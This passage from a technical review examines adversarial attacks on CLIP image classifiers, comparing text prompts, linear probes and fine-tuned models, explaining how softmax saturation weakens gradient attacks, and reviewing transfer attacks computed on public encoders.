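Papers that propose defences for CLIP usually test the unprotected model as a baseline, and most find that attacks reduce its accuracy to zero or close to it. In *Diversifying Counterattacks* (2025), only ten steps of PGD at 4/255 reduced CLIP's accuracy from 85.08% to 0.00% on CIFAR-10 and from 96.41% to 0.04% on STL-10, another ten-class dataset. *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2026), which studies prompt learning and evaluates defences at perturbation sizes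 from 1/255 to 4/255, reports 0.0% accuracy for plain CLIP on all eight datasets in its main comparison.

*Backdoor as Probe* (2026) gives slightly higher baselines. ViT-B/32 kept between 0.3% and 6.6% accuracy on four groups of datasets, and ViT-L/14 kept between 0.2% and 4.0%. These figures probably refer to ε = 1/255, since the paper describes 4/255 as a larger setting in another experiment. A few images still classified correctly at 1/255 would fit the DeepFool results, where half the images needed a perturbation less than a quarter that size.

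On ViT-B/32, a perturbation of 2/255 is about ten times the median perturbation that DeepFool found for standard prompts on ImageNet. By the first-order formula, a linear probe on the same features would need a ratio of margin to gradient roughly ten times that of the standard prompts for half the images to withstand an attack of that size. Learned prompts increased the median perturbation by at most 27%, though a linear probe's weights are less constrained.

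### Linear probes on frozen features

Published white-box attacks on linear probes over unmodified CLIP features are rare. The clearest test comes from image forensics. De Rosa, Guillaro and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Adversarial Robustness of CLIP for AI-generated Image Detection*, attacked eight detectors that classify images as real or AI-generated. Four of them use CLIP-type encoders:

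| Encoder | Head | Trained weights |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L | One linear layer | Head only |
| EVA-CLIP ViT-g | One linear layer | Head only |
| CLIP ViT-B | Two linear layers | Whole network |
| CLIP ViT-B, stronger image augmentation | Two linear layers | Whole network |

EVA-CLIP is a larger model from the same family. The other four detectors are convolutional networks. De Rosa and colleagues attacked 1,000 real photographs and 1,000 generated images with PGD and two variants that apply random changes, such as resizing or compression, during the attack. All three attacks succeeded 100% of the time on all eight detectors. A universal attack, which adds the same perturbation to every image, succeeded more than 70% of the time on each detector.

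The attack strengths, ε = 8 and ε = 16, are hard to compare with those in other studies. De Rosa and colleagues describe their PGD attack as an L2 version, which limits the overall length of the perturbation instead of the change to each pixel value. They report an average peak signal-to-noise ratio, a measure of image distortion, of above 36 decibels at the weaker strength and above 30 at the stronger one. These ratios correspond to typical pixel changes of at most about 4 and 8 steps out of 255. Both are large compared with the fifth of a step that was enough to attack half the ImageNet images successfully with text prompts on ViT-B/32.

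The experiment therefore shows that freezing CLIP and training a linear head does not protect a classifier from perturbations of this size. It doesn't show whether frozen or retrained detectors are easier to fool, because the attack success rate reached 100% on all of them. Smaller perturbations might reveal a difference, but it could be due to the encoders' different sizes. The result also may not carry over to a 1,000-class probe at small ε, because a two-class detector has only one decision boundary.

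The perturbations had similar patterns on all four CLIP-type detectors. They were concentrated in coarse and medium-scale image detail. Their frequency spectrum was cross-shaped, which De Rosa and colleagues attribute to the way Vision Transformers cut images into square patches. The similarity between frozen and retrained detectors suggests that the architecture shapes the perturbations more than the head does, but it does not measure how small they can be.

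Wang and colleagues attacked linear probes as well, but trained them on supervised encoders instead of CLIP. For CIFAR-10, they compared these probes with CLIP and text prompts. The median smallest perturbations that DeepFool found were:

| Architecture | Supervised encoder, linear probe | CLIP, standard prompts | CLIP, learned prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 |
| ResNet-101 | 0.0002 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 |
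| ViT-B/32 | 0.0106 | 0.0020 | 0.0023 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.0026 | 0.0020 | 0.0030 |

A linear probe can be either more or less robust than a text-prompt classifier of the same architecture. With ResNets, CLIP with text prompts needed about twice the perturbation that the probe did. With ViT-B/32, the probe needed about five times as much as CLIP. The classifiers differ in both encoder and head, so these results don't show how robust a probe on CLIP's own features would be.

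In the benchmark's DeepFool results for Vision Transformers, learned prompts had their largest effect on ViT-B/16, an increase of about half. The iterated gradient attacks found a median of 0.002 with either kind of prompt, so part of that increase may come from DeepFool's search rather than a real difference between the heads.

### How a weak attack can create a false difference

One model can look more robust than another simply because the attack works badly on it. In an appendix to *Foundation Model-Oriented Robustness*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) reported that plain CLIP resisted an attack better than XCiT-L12, a Vision Transformer that other researchers had adversarially trained. They call the comparison a quick experiment and name the attack as the one-step FGSM, but their table shows a targeted attack over 80 steps.

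| Steps | CLIP, true class | CLIP, target class | XCiT, true class | XCiT, target class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67.5% | 0.5% | 74.4% | 7.3% |
| 20 | 50.8% | 9.9% | 40.7% | 20.1% |
| 60 | 21.8% | 21.4% | 14.1% | 47.6% |
| 80 | 18.1% | 33.4% | 13.4% | 52.1% |

The percentages are the probabilities that each model assigned to the two classes. XCiT gave the target class a higher probability than the true class well before CLIP did, and Zhang and colleagues interpreted CLIP's slower change as greater robustness. But by step 80 both models gave the target class the higher probability, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that continuing the attack eventually changes CLIP's decision.

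The number of steps is a poor measure of robustness. CLIP started with a much lower probability for the target, so the attack had to raise it further. The comparison also gives neither a perturbation size nor the number of images, and it reports probabilities instead of robust accuracy. A model that takes more steps to fool may still fail at a smaller ε. Zhang and colleagues list the CLIP encoder ViT-B/32 among their models, and in Schlarmann and colleagues' stronger test, its accuracy on ImageNet fell to 0.0% at ε = 2/255.

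Wang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results show more clearly how much a robustness comparison can depend on the attack. Their linear probe on a supervised ViT-B/16 kept 91.3% accuracy under FGSM at ε = 8/255 and 91.1% under iterated FGSM. CLIP with the same architecture and standard prompts kept 30.2% and 0%. But DeepFool reduced both to 0% at the same ε, with similar median perturbations of 0.0026 for the probe and 0.0020 for CLIP.

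Two other details suggest that the gradient attacks failed on the probe. Attacks with many steps were barely stronger than attacks with one, although extra steps normally make an attack much stronger. Attacks that only query the model also lowered the probe's accuracy more than the gradient attacks did, to about 84%, even though they had less information. Vanishing gradients would explain both results.

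### Why the gradient can vanish

An ordinary untargeted attack raises the cross-entropy for the correct class y. If p_j is the probability that the classifier gives to a rival class j, the gradient with respect to the pixels is

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{j\neq y} p_j\,\big(\nabla_x s_j - \nabla_x s_y\big)$$

Each term points in the direction that closes the gap between one rival's score and the correct score, weighted by the rival's probability. With two classes and a score gap m, the wrong class has probability

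$$p_j = \frac{1}{1+e^{m}}$$

For m = 20, this weight is about 2×10⁻⁹. In exact arithmetic, that would not weaken PGD, which uses only the sign of each gradient entry. But half precision, a 16-bit number format that saves memory and time, has no positive value below about 6×10⁻⁸, so 2×10⁻⁹ rounds to zero. The gradient then vanishes, which is the problem that Croce and Hein found with cross-entropy attacks. It is called softmax saturation, after the function that converts scores into probabilities.

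Part of the gradient can disappear earlier. Software usually computes one term for the rival, with weight p_j, and another for the correct class, with weight p_y − 1. When p_y is close enough to 1, the computer rounds it to exactly 1 and the second term disappears. The attack can then raise the rival's score but no longer tries to lower the correct one. If the computer performs every operation in the stated format, the results for two classes are:

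| Score gap | Probability of the wrong class | Half precision (16-bit) | Single precision (32-bit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7×10⁻³ | Both terms remain | Both terms remain |
| 10 | 5×10⁻⁵ | Only the rival's term remains | Both terms remain |
| 20 | 2×10⁻⁹ | Both terms are zero | Only the rival's term remains |
| 110 | 2×10⁻⁴⁸ | Both terms are zero | Both terms are zero |

Many programs keep some intermediate results in a more precise format, which delays the problem. Small gradients can also round to zero later, during backpropagation through the encoder.

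Softmax saturation can affect the three kinds of CLIP classifier differently. Text-prompt scores are cosines, which lie between −1 and 1, so without the scale τ two scores can differ by at most 2. In a two-class problem, the rival class then has a probability of at least 12%, and the softmax cannot saturate. In OpenAI's released models τ is about 100, which turns a cosine difference of 0.2 into a score gap of 20. The scores of a linear probe or a fine-tuned head have no fixed range, and training on classes that are easy to separate can keep increasing the gaps between them. Under the same cross-entropy attack, a trained head could therefore look more robust than text prompts without τ only because the head's gradients have vanished. If the attack includes τ and uses half precision, the text prompts could look more robust for the same reason.

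Omitting τ has its own drawback, because with 1,000 classes the attack spreads its effort over many rivals that it has little chance of reaching. Suppose one rival trails the correct class by 0.05 in cosine similarity and another by 0.15. The nearer rival gets only 1.1 times the weight of the other without τ, but about 22,000 times the weight with τ = 100.

The simplest loss that avoids saturation is the margin loss, which is the highest rival class score minus the true class's score. Its gradient contains no probabilities, so both scores keep their full weight in it however confident the classifier is. DeepFool also uses differences between scores, which may be why it succeeded on the ViT-B/16 probe. AutoAttack's rescaled margin loss avoids saturation too, but it needs at least three classes, so tests of a two-class detector have to use the plain margin loss.

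Targeted cross-entropy also works at the start of an attack. When p_y is near 1, the gradient of −log p_t for a target class t is close to the gradient of the correct score minus that of the target score. Zhang and colleagues used a targeted attack, so saturation is unlikely to explain their result. Saturation also did not stop Fort's attack.

Schlarmann and colleagues also describe attacks in single precision as stronger than those in half precision, but say they take more compute. When they attacked systems that connect CLIP to a language model, they first ran a less demanding attack in half precision, then used single precision on the images that survived. For the classification tests, they used a targeted version of the rescaled margin loss because they considered the untargeted version weaker.

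Some surprisingly high scores have explanations other than saturation. *Battle of the Backbones* (2023), a comparison of pretrained encoders, reports that a CLIP ViT-B model kept 47.91% accuracy on ImageNet at 1/255 and 28.35% at 2/255 under 20 steps of PGD. Although the paper also evaluates linear probes, the attacked model was probably fully fine-tuned. Its clean accuracy of 85.19% matches that of the fine-tuned version, while the probe reached 79.74%.

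The fine-tuned model's 28.35% looks like a large gain over the 0.0% for text prompts at 2/255. Saturation probably did not cause it, at least in single precision, because the fine-tuning used label smoothing, which trains the model to give the correct class a probability of about 0.9 instead of 1. With 1,000 classes, that corresponds to a score gap of about 9, too small for the gradient terms to vanish. However, the encoder was trained on LAION-2B, a public collection of image and text pairs, not on OpenAI's data. The attack was also shorter than Schlarmann and colleagues' and used a fixed step size. Running their two attacks on both the fine-tuned model and the same LAION encoder with text prompts would show how much of the gain comes from fine-tuning.

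## What ordinary full fine-tuning does to attack success

Full fine-tuning changes the encoder as well as the head, usually with clean images and no defense against attacks. Two kinds of experiment show how this affects vulnerability. One measures accuracy under attack throughout training, but on an encoder other than CLIP. The other compares public CLIP with a copy fine-tuned on clean images, but only after fine-tuning ends.

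### Robust accuracy during training

Li and colleagues, whose Gaussian model the theory section covers, started from a ViT-Base encoder pretrained on ImageNet-21k, a set of 14 million labelled images in 21,843 classes. They adapted it to five datasets with seven methods: full fine-tuning, linear probing and five methods that train only a small share of the weights. Across these runs and a separate study of distribution shift, they fine-tuned 231 models and ran about 2,100 adversarial robustness tests. The attack was 15-step PGD at ε = 1/255 with a step size of ε/4. They ran it every 50 training steps at first and less often after step 700.

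On Caltech-256, a dataset of everyday objects in 256 classes, clean accuracy reached about 90% within 1,000 steps. Robust accuracy rose to about 25% near step 400, then fell steadily to about 10% by the end of training. Li and colleagues report this pattern for full fine-tuning and three of the partial methods together. If clean accuracy was no higher than 90% at step 400, the attack success rate at that step was at most about 72%. By the end of training, it was about 89%.

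The early rise in robust accuracy is weak evidence about the encoder. Robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, and a randomly initialised head over 256 classes starts with a clean accuracy of about 0.4%. Robust accuracy therefore had to start near zero and could rise only as the head learned the task. Li and colleagues also attribute the rise to randomly initialised weights adapting to the new data.

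The later fall in robust accuracy is more informative, because clean accuracy did not fall with it. Li and colleagues think the model increasingly relies on features that predict the label well but are easy to perturb. Training on clean images normally widens the margins, so under the first-order formula, the drop suggests that the gradients grew faster than the margins. Softmax saturation is unlikely to have caused the drop, because it would make robust accuracy look too high late in training.

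Most of the datasets are small, so the fall might be a form of overfitting. In the published version, Li and colleagues added Places365, which has about 1.8 million scene images. Final clean accuracy was about 50% and robust accuracy about 5%, and they considered both too low to draw conclusions about the trend. The final attack success rate was still about 90%, as on Caltech-256, so the larger dataset did not obviously help.

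### Comparing linear probing and full fine-tuning

To compare the methods, Li and colleagues plotted the clean and robust accuracy of every checkpoint in a run. They kept those that no other checkpoint beat on both measures, which form the Pareto frontier. They then extended its ends and measured the area it enclosed.

Suppose a run passes through three checkpoints, with clean accuracies of 60%, 80% and 90% and robust accuracies of 20%, 25% and 10%. The second checkpoint beats the first on both measures, so the frontier consists of the second and third. If the frontier extends straight to the axes, the area under it up to 80% clean accuracy is 0.80 × 0.25 = 0.20. The strip from 80% to 90% adds about 0.02, for a total of 0.22. The final checkpoint alone would score only 0.09. The area therefore mostly reflects the peak robust accuracy, which a user who trains to the end does not get.

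| Method | What it trains besides the head | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Caltech-256 | CUB-200 (birds) | Stanford Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | Nothing | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Full fine-tuning | All weights | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| BitFit | Bias terms | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| LoRA | Low-rank changes to attention weights | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
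| Adapter | Small added layers | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Compacter | Compressed added layers | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| (IA)³ | Scaling factors for activations | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0.05 |

Full fine-tuning had a larger area than linear probing on all five datasets, though by only 0.01 on two. BitFit had the largest area on the two CIFAR datasets and Compacter on the other three. Full fine-tuning also beat LoRA and Adapter on Caltech-256, and Compacter and (IA)³ on CIFAR-10, although Li and colleagues write that linear probing and full fine-tuning underperform on every dataset. The areas in their table put Compacter 24% above the average on Caltech-256 and 57.5% above it on Stanford Dogs, but the abstract gives the 57.5% figure for Caltech-256.

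The probe's small areas don't show that freezing an encoder makes a classifier easier to fool, because lower accuracy on clean images also shrinks the area, whatever the attack success rate. The probe may also have had too little training, since its listed learning rates are at most 0.00001 in the attack experiments but 0.0005 or more in the distribution-shift experiments. The low rates could be a misprint, because BitFit's listed rates are similarly low and it still reached about 90% clean accuracy on Caltech-256 within 1,000 steps.

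The areas are also not fully consistent with the reported peak. If the frontier extends straight to the axes, the area cannot exceed the run's highest robust accuracy. BitFit's area of 0.33 on Caltech-256 would then require a peak of at least 33%, well above the 25% in the text. The 25% is probably a rough figure for several curves.

Li and colleagues say the results match their theoretical model, in which simpler tasks lead to more robust classifiers. The shape of the frontiers partly fits that model. Robust accuracy stayed fairly stable over the last two points of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, but it dropped sharply over the last ten on Caltech-256 and the bird and dog datasets. The areas do not fit, because CIFAR-10, which they consider the simplest task, averages 0.12, lower than the 0.27 for Caltech-256.

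Li and colleagues measured accuracy under distribution shift by fine-tuning on one style of image, such as clip art, and testing on others. This accuracy rose during fine-tuning and then levelled off, with only a slight decline after convergence. Full fine-tuning did best at 73% and linear probing worst at 61%. Someone who monitored only this kind of robustness would have missed the growing vulnerability to attack.

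These experiments can't answer the question for CLIP. Their encoder learned from class labels instead of captions, and they include no text-prompt head. Without that head, there is no working classifier at step 0, so there is no way to measure how robust the encoder was on the task before fine-tuning. CLIP with text prompts already has a working classifier at that step.

### CLIP before and after fine-tuning on clean images

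Three papers on defending CLIP include a version fine-tuned on clean images as a baseline: *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), *Text-Guided Attention is All You Need for Zero-Shot Robustness* (Yu, Zhang and Xu, 2024), and the test-time defence paper by Xing and colleagues. The first two propose the adversarial training methods PMG-AFT and TGA-ZSR, which a later section covers.

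All three papers fine-tuned the ViT-B/32 image encoder on TinyImageNet, a 200-class dataset of small images drawn from ImageNet. They classified with text prompts before and after fine-tuning, so the comparison mainly reflects the change in the encoder. They tested on TinyImageNet and on 15 or 16 datasets not used for fine-tuning. The first two papers' averages for those other datasets are recalculated here without TinyImageNet.

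| Paper | Test | TinyImageNet, original | TinyImageNet, fine-tuned | Other datasets, original | Other datasets, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Zhang and colleagues | Clean images | 56.0% | 58.6% | 60.2% | 54.5% |
| | PGD, 10 steps, 1/255 | 0.39% | 0.39% | 18.5% | 14.7% |
| Yu and colleagues | Clean images | 57.3% | 79.0% | 64.9% | 52.7% |
| | PGD, 100 steps, 1/255 | 0.88% | 13.55% | 5.2% | 6.6% |
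| | AutoAttack, 1/255 | 0.02% | 0.08% | 0.10% | 0.26% |
| Xing and colleagues | Clean images | 57.6% | 77.1% | 61.5% | 55.8% |
| | PGD, 10 steps, 1/255 | 0.19% | 2.19% | 2.70% | 2.91% |
| | CW, 10 steps, 1/255 | 0.36% | 1.06% | 3.54% | 2.86% |
| | PGD, 10 steps, 4/255 | 0.00% | 2.19% | 0.09% | 0.96% |

CW is an attack by Carlini and Wagner that works with differences between class scores instead of the cross-entropy loss.

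On TinyImageNet, fine-tuning left robust accuracy under PGD at 1/255 unchanged in one paper, raised it by two points in another and raised it by almost 13 in the third. On the other datasets, robust accuracy fell by about four points in one paper and rose slightly in the other two. Clean accuracy on those datasets fell by between 6 and 12 points in all three papers.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues provide the weakest evidence of the three papers. Their fine-tuning barely changed clean accuracy on TinyImageNet, while fine-tuning in the other two papers raised it by about 20 points. Many of their percentages are multiples of 1/512, which suggests that they tested on small subsets of the images. If so, 0.39% may represent only one or two images.

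The attack used by Wang, Zhang and colleagues also seems to have been weak. In their tests, the original CLIP kept 42.18% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 10-step PGD, compared with 0.74% in the paper by Xing and colleagues, which used the same number of steps and the same ε. On PCAM, a two-class set of medical images, PGD lowered accuracy only from 53.40% to 51.61%, while AutoAttack lowered it to 0.16%. Wang, Zhang and colleagues did not report AutoAttack results for the clean-fine-tuned model, so their four-point loss on the other datasets may reflect how well PGD worked on each model.

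In the supplement, Wang, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 instead. Clean accuracy rose from 63.47% to 77.73%, but robust accuracy under the same attack fell from 19.53% to 15.43%, so the attack success rate rose from 69% to 80%. This is the clearest case in the three papers of clean fine-tuning making CLIP easier to fool on the task it was fine-tuned for. The evidence is still thin. The original CLIP's robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 is 17.57% in the main paper and 19.53% in the supplement, so differences of two points can arise with no change to the model.

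### Why the largest gain is not real

In the results of Yu and colleagues, the rise in accuracy under PGD from 0.88% to 13.55% corresponds to a fall in the attack success rate on TinyImageNet from 98.5% to 83%. But AutoAttack at the same ε reduced the fine-tuned model's accuracy to 0.08%, an attack success rate of 99.9%. Almost all the images that survived PGD were therefore vulnerable, and PGD had failed to find a perturbation that worked. By contrast, a model that Yu and colleagues fine-tuned adversarially scored 51.59% under PGD and 50.48% under AutoAttack.

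Their PGD attack used a step size of 1/255, equal to the perturbation limit, so it could not make fine adjustments however many steps it took.

Another warning sign is that the clean-fine-tuned model's robust accuracy hardly depended on the perturbation size. It averaged 12.44% over attacks at 1/255, 2/255 and 4/255, close to its 13.55% at 1/255 alone. Larger perturbations normally cause many more misclassifications, unless the attack is failing for some other reason. The adversarially fine-tuned model did show this drop, averaging 29.33% over the three sizes compared with 51.59% at 1/255.

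Results from Xing and colleagues allow a stricter check. Their fine-tuned model kept 2.19% accuracy on TinyImageNet under PGD at both 1/255 and 4/255, but only 1.06% under CW at 1/255. Every perturbation allowed at 1/255 is also allowed at 4/255, so the true robust accuracy at 4/255 is at most 1.06%, less than half the 2.19% measured with PGD.

PGD's cross-entropy loss probably contributes to the problem. On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning raised accuracy under PGD from 0.74% to 3.34%, but under CW only from 0.87% to 0.94%. The softmax may have saturated if the attack included CLIP's scale τ. If it did not, the attack may have put too much weight on classes whose scores were far below the correct one's.

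Since an attack can only overstate robustness, the lower of two results for the same model is the better estimate. For Xing and colleagues' other datasets, the lower results are 2.70% before fine-tuning and 2.86% after it, which is practically no change.

The change in accuracy also varied widely between datasets. In Yu and colleagues' PGD results, accuracy rose after fine-tuning from 2.42% to 19.92% on CIFAR-10 and from 26.11% to 40.00% on STL-10. Excluding those two datasets and CIFAR-100, average accuracy on the remaining 12 fell from 4.1% to 2.9%. The three datasets with the largest gains contain small images, as TinyImageNet does, so fine-tuning may have made the model more confident on enlarged, blurry images. Under AutoAttack, accuracy was 0.03% on CIFAR-10 and 0.91% on STL-10.

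### Sensitivity to random noise

Xing and colleagues also measured how much the encoder reacts to small pixel changes in general. They added random noise n to clean images, drawing each value uniformly between −ε and ε, and calculated how far the embedding moved relative to its length:

$$r(x)=\frac{\lVert e(x+n)-e(x)\rVert_2}{\lVert e(x)\rVert_2}$$

Here e(x) is the image embedding before normalisation. They call this ratio τ, but it is unrelated to CLIP's scale. They averaged it over randomly chosen images from 16 datasets and compared the original encoder with several fine-tuned ones. Clean fine-tuning on TinyImageNet reduced the ratio "to some extent", while adversarial fine-tuning reduced it by orders of magnitude. They show the results in a chart and do not state how much clean fine-tuning reduced the ratio.

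A modest reduction in this ratio doesn't imply that attacks need larger perturbations. For small noise, the expected squared movement of the embedding is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert J n\rVert_2^2=\frac{\varepsilon^2}{3}\,\lVert J\rVert_F^2$$

where J is the encoder's Jacobian and the right-hand norm adds up the squares of all its entries. The ratio thus measures average sensitivity over all pixel directions. An attacker needs only one direction, the one that lowers the margin fastest.

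The best attack changes a margin far more than random noise does. If v is the gradient of the margin, noise typically changes the margin by ε‖v‖₂/√3, while the best attack changes it by ε‖v‖₁. When all 150,528 entries of v have the same magnitude, the attack's effect is √(3 × 150,528) = 672 times as large. Real gradients are less even, so the factor is smaller, but testing with random noise still reveals little about the worst case.

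Attack success also depends on the margin between classes. If fine-tuning shrank every movement of the embedding by 20% and also shrank the distances between classes by 20%, the smallest successful perturbation would stay the same. Something like this may have happened on the datasets not used for fine-tuning. There, the encoder reacted less to noise, but clean accuracy fell, and robust accuracy under CW fell from 3.54% to 2.86%.

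### How much robustness fine-tuning adds

For CLIP ViT-B/32 with text prompts, clean fine-tuning on TinyImageNet added too little robustness at ε = 1/255 to matter in practice. The best evidence is the AutoAttack result, in which accuracy under attack rose by 0.06 percentage points on TinyImageNet and about 0.16 on the other datasets.

Fine-tuning may still change robustness at smaller perturbation sizes. On ImageNet, a perturbation of about a fifth of 1/255 was enough to fool the original encoder on half the images. If fine-tuning doubled the perturbation that a typical image needs, most images would still fail at 1/255, and the published tests would show almost no change. The tests would not reveal a loss of robustness either, because the original model's accuracy under attack was already close to zero. A search for the smallest successful perturbation, as in the DeepFool measurements of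 the previous section, could detect either change.

Full fine-tuning with a learned head might give a different result. The fine-tuned encoder in *Battle of the Backbones* kept 47.91% accuracy on ImageNet at 1/255, but the paper attacked it only with PGD. Given the results of Yu and colleagues, the true figure could be much lower.

### Whether early stopping would help

On Caltech-256, Li and colleagues' curve suggests that stopping near step 400 would keep robust accuracy at about 25% instead of 10%. It would also lower clean accuracy, perhaps by up to ten points, since robustness fell sharply as the model gained its last ten points of clean accuracy. If clean accuracy at that step was 80%, the attack success rate would fall from 89% to 69%. This is a real improvement under this attack, but an attacker would still succeed on most images.

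Clean validation accuracy was still rising when robustness began to fall, so a user could not use it to find the right checkpoint. They would have to test the model regularly during training with a strong attack, because a weak one could lead them to choose a checkpoint where PGD happens to fail but a stronger attack would succeed.

Early stopping is less promising for CLIP with text prompts. Its accuracy under AutoAttack at 1/255 is almost zero both before and after fine-tuning, so stopping early could help only if robustness peaked in between. None of the three CLIP papers reports robust accuracy at intermediate checkpoints. The peak on Caltech-256 is weak evidence that CLIP has a similar peak, because it came partly from a randomly initialized head learning the task, and CLIP's text-prompt head already works before fine-tuning.

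## Attacks made on the public encoder and used against adapted models

The gradient attacks in the previous sections used the weights of the adapted model, which its owner can keep private. But its CLIP encoder usually came from a public download, so an attacker can compute a perturbation on the public copy and use it against the adapted model. The success rate of these transfer attacks shows how much of the encoder's vulnerability remains after adaptation.

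### Why the attacker doesn't need the head

An ordinary attack raises the loss of a particular classifier. Inkawhich, McDonald and Luley (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Foundational Vision Models*, instead turn the feature vector as far as possible from its clean direction:

$$\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \cos\big(u(x+\delta),\,u(x)\big)$$

The formula contains no labels, class names or head weights. To see why the prediction usually changes anyway, take features z of length one and let c be the cosine that the attack reaches. The new features are cz + √(1−c²)q, where q is a unit vector at right angles to z. For any linear head without biases, the margin over a rival class j becomes

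$$m_j' = c\,m_j + \sqrt{1-c^2}\,(w_y-w_j)\cdot q$$

At c = 1/2, half of the original margin is left. At c = 0, none is left, and the predicted class depends entirely on q. At c = −1, every margin changes sign, so the correct class falls from first place to last. This holds for all such heads at once, including text prompts, which make the same decisions as a linear head on u(x). A probe's biases don't shrink with c, so they can pull the prediction towards classes with large biases.

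The objective does not steer q towards a class boundary, which is a disadvantage for the attacker. An attack with access to the head can concentrate the change in features along directions that the head uses. This attack may move the features a long way in directions that the head ignores, so it should need larger perturbations.

An early attack of this kind, from Ban and Dong's *Pre-trained Adversarial Perturbations* (2022), computes one perturbation for all images by making the features in the encoder's early layers as large as possible. In *Downstream Transfer Attack* (2024), Zheng, Ma and colleagues call it the first method for attacking fine-tuned models.

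### Frozen encoders with different heads

Inkawhich and colleagues tested their attack on public CLIP encoders used with text prompts to classify pet breeds (Oxford Pets), dishes (Food-101) and two subsets of ImageNet with 20 and 100 classes. They ran it for 20 steps at ε = 16/255, almost 80 times the median perturbation DeepFool needed on ImageNet for ViT-B/32 with standard prompts. The table gives accuracy before and after the attack when the attacker has the right encoder but knows nothing about the prompts.

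| Encoder | Oxford Pets | Food-101 | ImageNet-20 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ViT-B/32 | 85.9% → 1.7% | 80.1% → 0.0% | 90.1% → 1.6% | 83.0% → 0.5% |
| OpenAI ViT-B/16 | 88.7% → 1.2% | 86.1% → 0.0% | 93.0% → 1.0% | 87.1% → 0.4% |
| OpenAI ViT-L/14 | 93.0% → 7.0% | 91.3% → 0.2% | 91.4% → 8.2% | 87.1% → 3.3% |
| LAION ViT-H/14 | 92.0% → 0.2% | 91.9% → 0.0% | 92.3% → 2.7% | 91.2% → 1.3% |

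The attack's lowest success rate is 91%, against ViT-L/14 on ImageNet-20. Random noise of the same size had very little effect. But an attack that ignores the head needs a larger perturbation. Schlarmann and colleagues, whose attack used the text-prompt scores, reduced ViT-L/14's accuracy to almost zero with a perturbation only an eighth as large. Inkawhich and colleagues also plotted the features of ViT-H/14 in two dimensions. The attacked images were still mixed in with the clean ones at 4/255 and separated only at 8/255.

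The attack also works, though less reliably, when the attacker guesses the wrong encoder. On Oxford Pets, perturbations computed on OpenAI's ViT-B/32 reduced the average accuracy of the other seven CLIP encoders in the study to 49.9%. Perturbations computed on ViT-H/14 reduced the average for the other encoders to 16.4%, and perturbations computed jointly on ViT-H/14 and a LAION ViT-B/32 reduced the average for the remaining six to 7.9%. The four Vision Transformers among those six had accuracies between 3.3% and 6.0%, and the two convolutional encoders, both ConvNeXts, had accuracies of 10.6% and 19.7%.

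To see whether the head matters, Inkawhich and colleagues put a linear probe and a nearest-neighbour classifier on the same frozen encoder. A nearest-neighbour classifier has no trained weights and labels an image by the most similar training images. They report accuracies for this test on DINOv2, trained on images alone, and SWAG, trained with weak labels, but not on CLIP. The test again uses Oxford Pets at 16/255.

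| Encoders used to compute the attack | DINOv2, probe | DINOv2, neighbours | SWAG, probe | SWAG, neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two CLIP encoders | 38.1% | 41.0% | 11.0% | 11.6% |
| Smaller DINOv2 | 3.2% | 3.7% | 14.7% | 16.1% |
| Smaller SWAG | 70.3% | 71.7% | 10.6% | 11.1% |
| Two CLIP and smaller DINOv2 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| Two CLIP and smaller SWAG | 30.6% | 32.7% | 4.8% | 5.2% |

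Changing the head changed accuracy by at most 2.9 points, while changing the attacked encoder changed it by 27 points under the two-CLIP attack and by 60 under the SWAG attack. For a CLIP target, a LAION ViT-L/14, the paper shows only each head's confidence scores. With both heads, the scores for attacked pet photos were similar to those for unrelated images.

This fits the earlier evidence that the encoder accounts for most of the vulnerability, but a different result was very unlikely because the attack is made without using the head and so can't exploit weaknesses specific to one head. Two heads with similar results here could still differ under an attack that uses their gradients.

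Both heads also learned from clean images only. In *Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024) tried to make the head robust. They froze ResNet-18 encoders and trained only the linear layer to recognise traffic signs, using TRADES, a form of adversarial training. Ban and Dong's attack and AdvEncoder, which trains a network to generate a single perturbation for all images, still had average success rates above 50%. Zhou and colleagues explain that freezing the encoder gives the attacker almost white-box access, since most of the deployed network is public.

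### Encoders that have changed since the download

After full fine-tuning, the attacker's copy no longer matches the deployed encoder. Zheng and colleagues measured how much this mismatch helps the defender. Their Downstream Transfer Attack (DTA) lowers the cosine similarity between each image patch's clean and attacked features, in the layers of the public encoder that are easiest to disturb. They used it at ε = 10/255 against classifiers for ten datasets.

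Zheng and colleagues used three ViT-Base encoders, none of them a CLIP model, that differ in pretraining. AugReg was trained on class labels, MAE by reconstructing hidden patches, and DINO by comparing views of unlabelled images. They adapted each encoder with full fine-tuning, LoRA, and AdaptFormer, which adds small trainable layers. LoRA and AdaptFormer both leave the original weights unchanged. For comparison, they ran Ban and Dong's attack and an older feature attack called NRDM. The table gives the share of test images that each classifier got wrong, averaged over the datasets.

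| Attack | Pretraining | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | AdaptFormer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTA | AugReg | 96.44% | 95.78% | 95.15% |
| DTA | MAE | 94.77% | 95.57% | 94.90% |
| DTA | DINO | 88.13% | 94.32% | 95.90% |
| DTA | Average of the three | 93.11% | 95.22% | 95.32% |
| NRDM | Average of the three | 82.49% | 85.81% | 92.53% |
| Ban and Dong | Average of the three | 50.72% | 63.22% | 66.50% |

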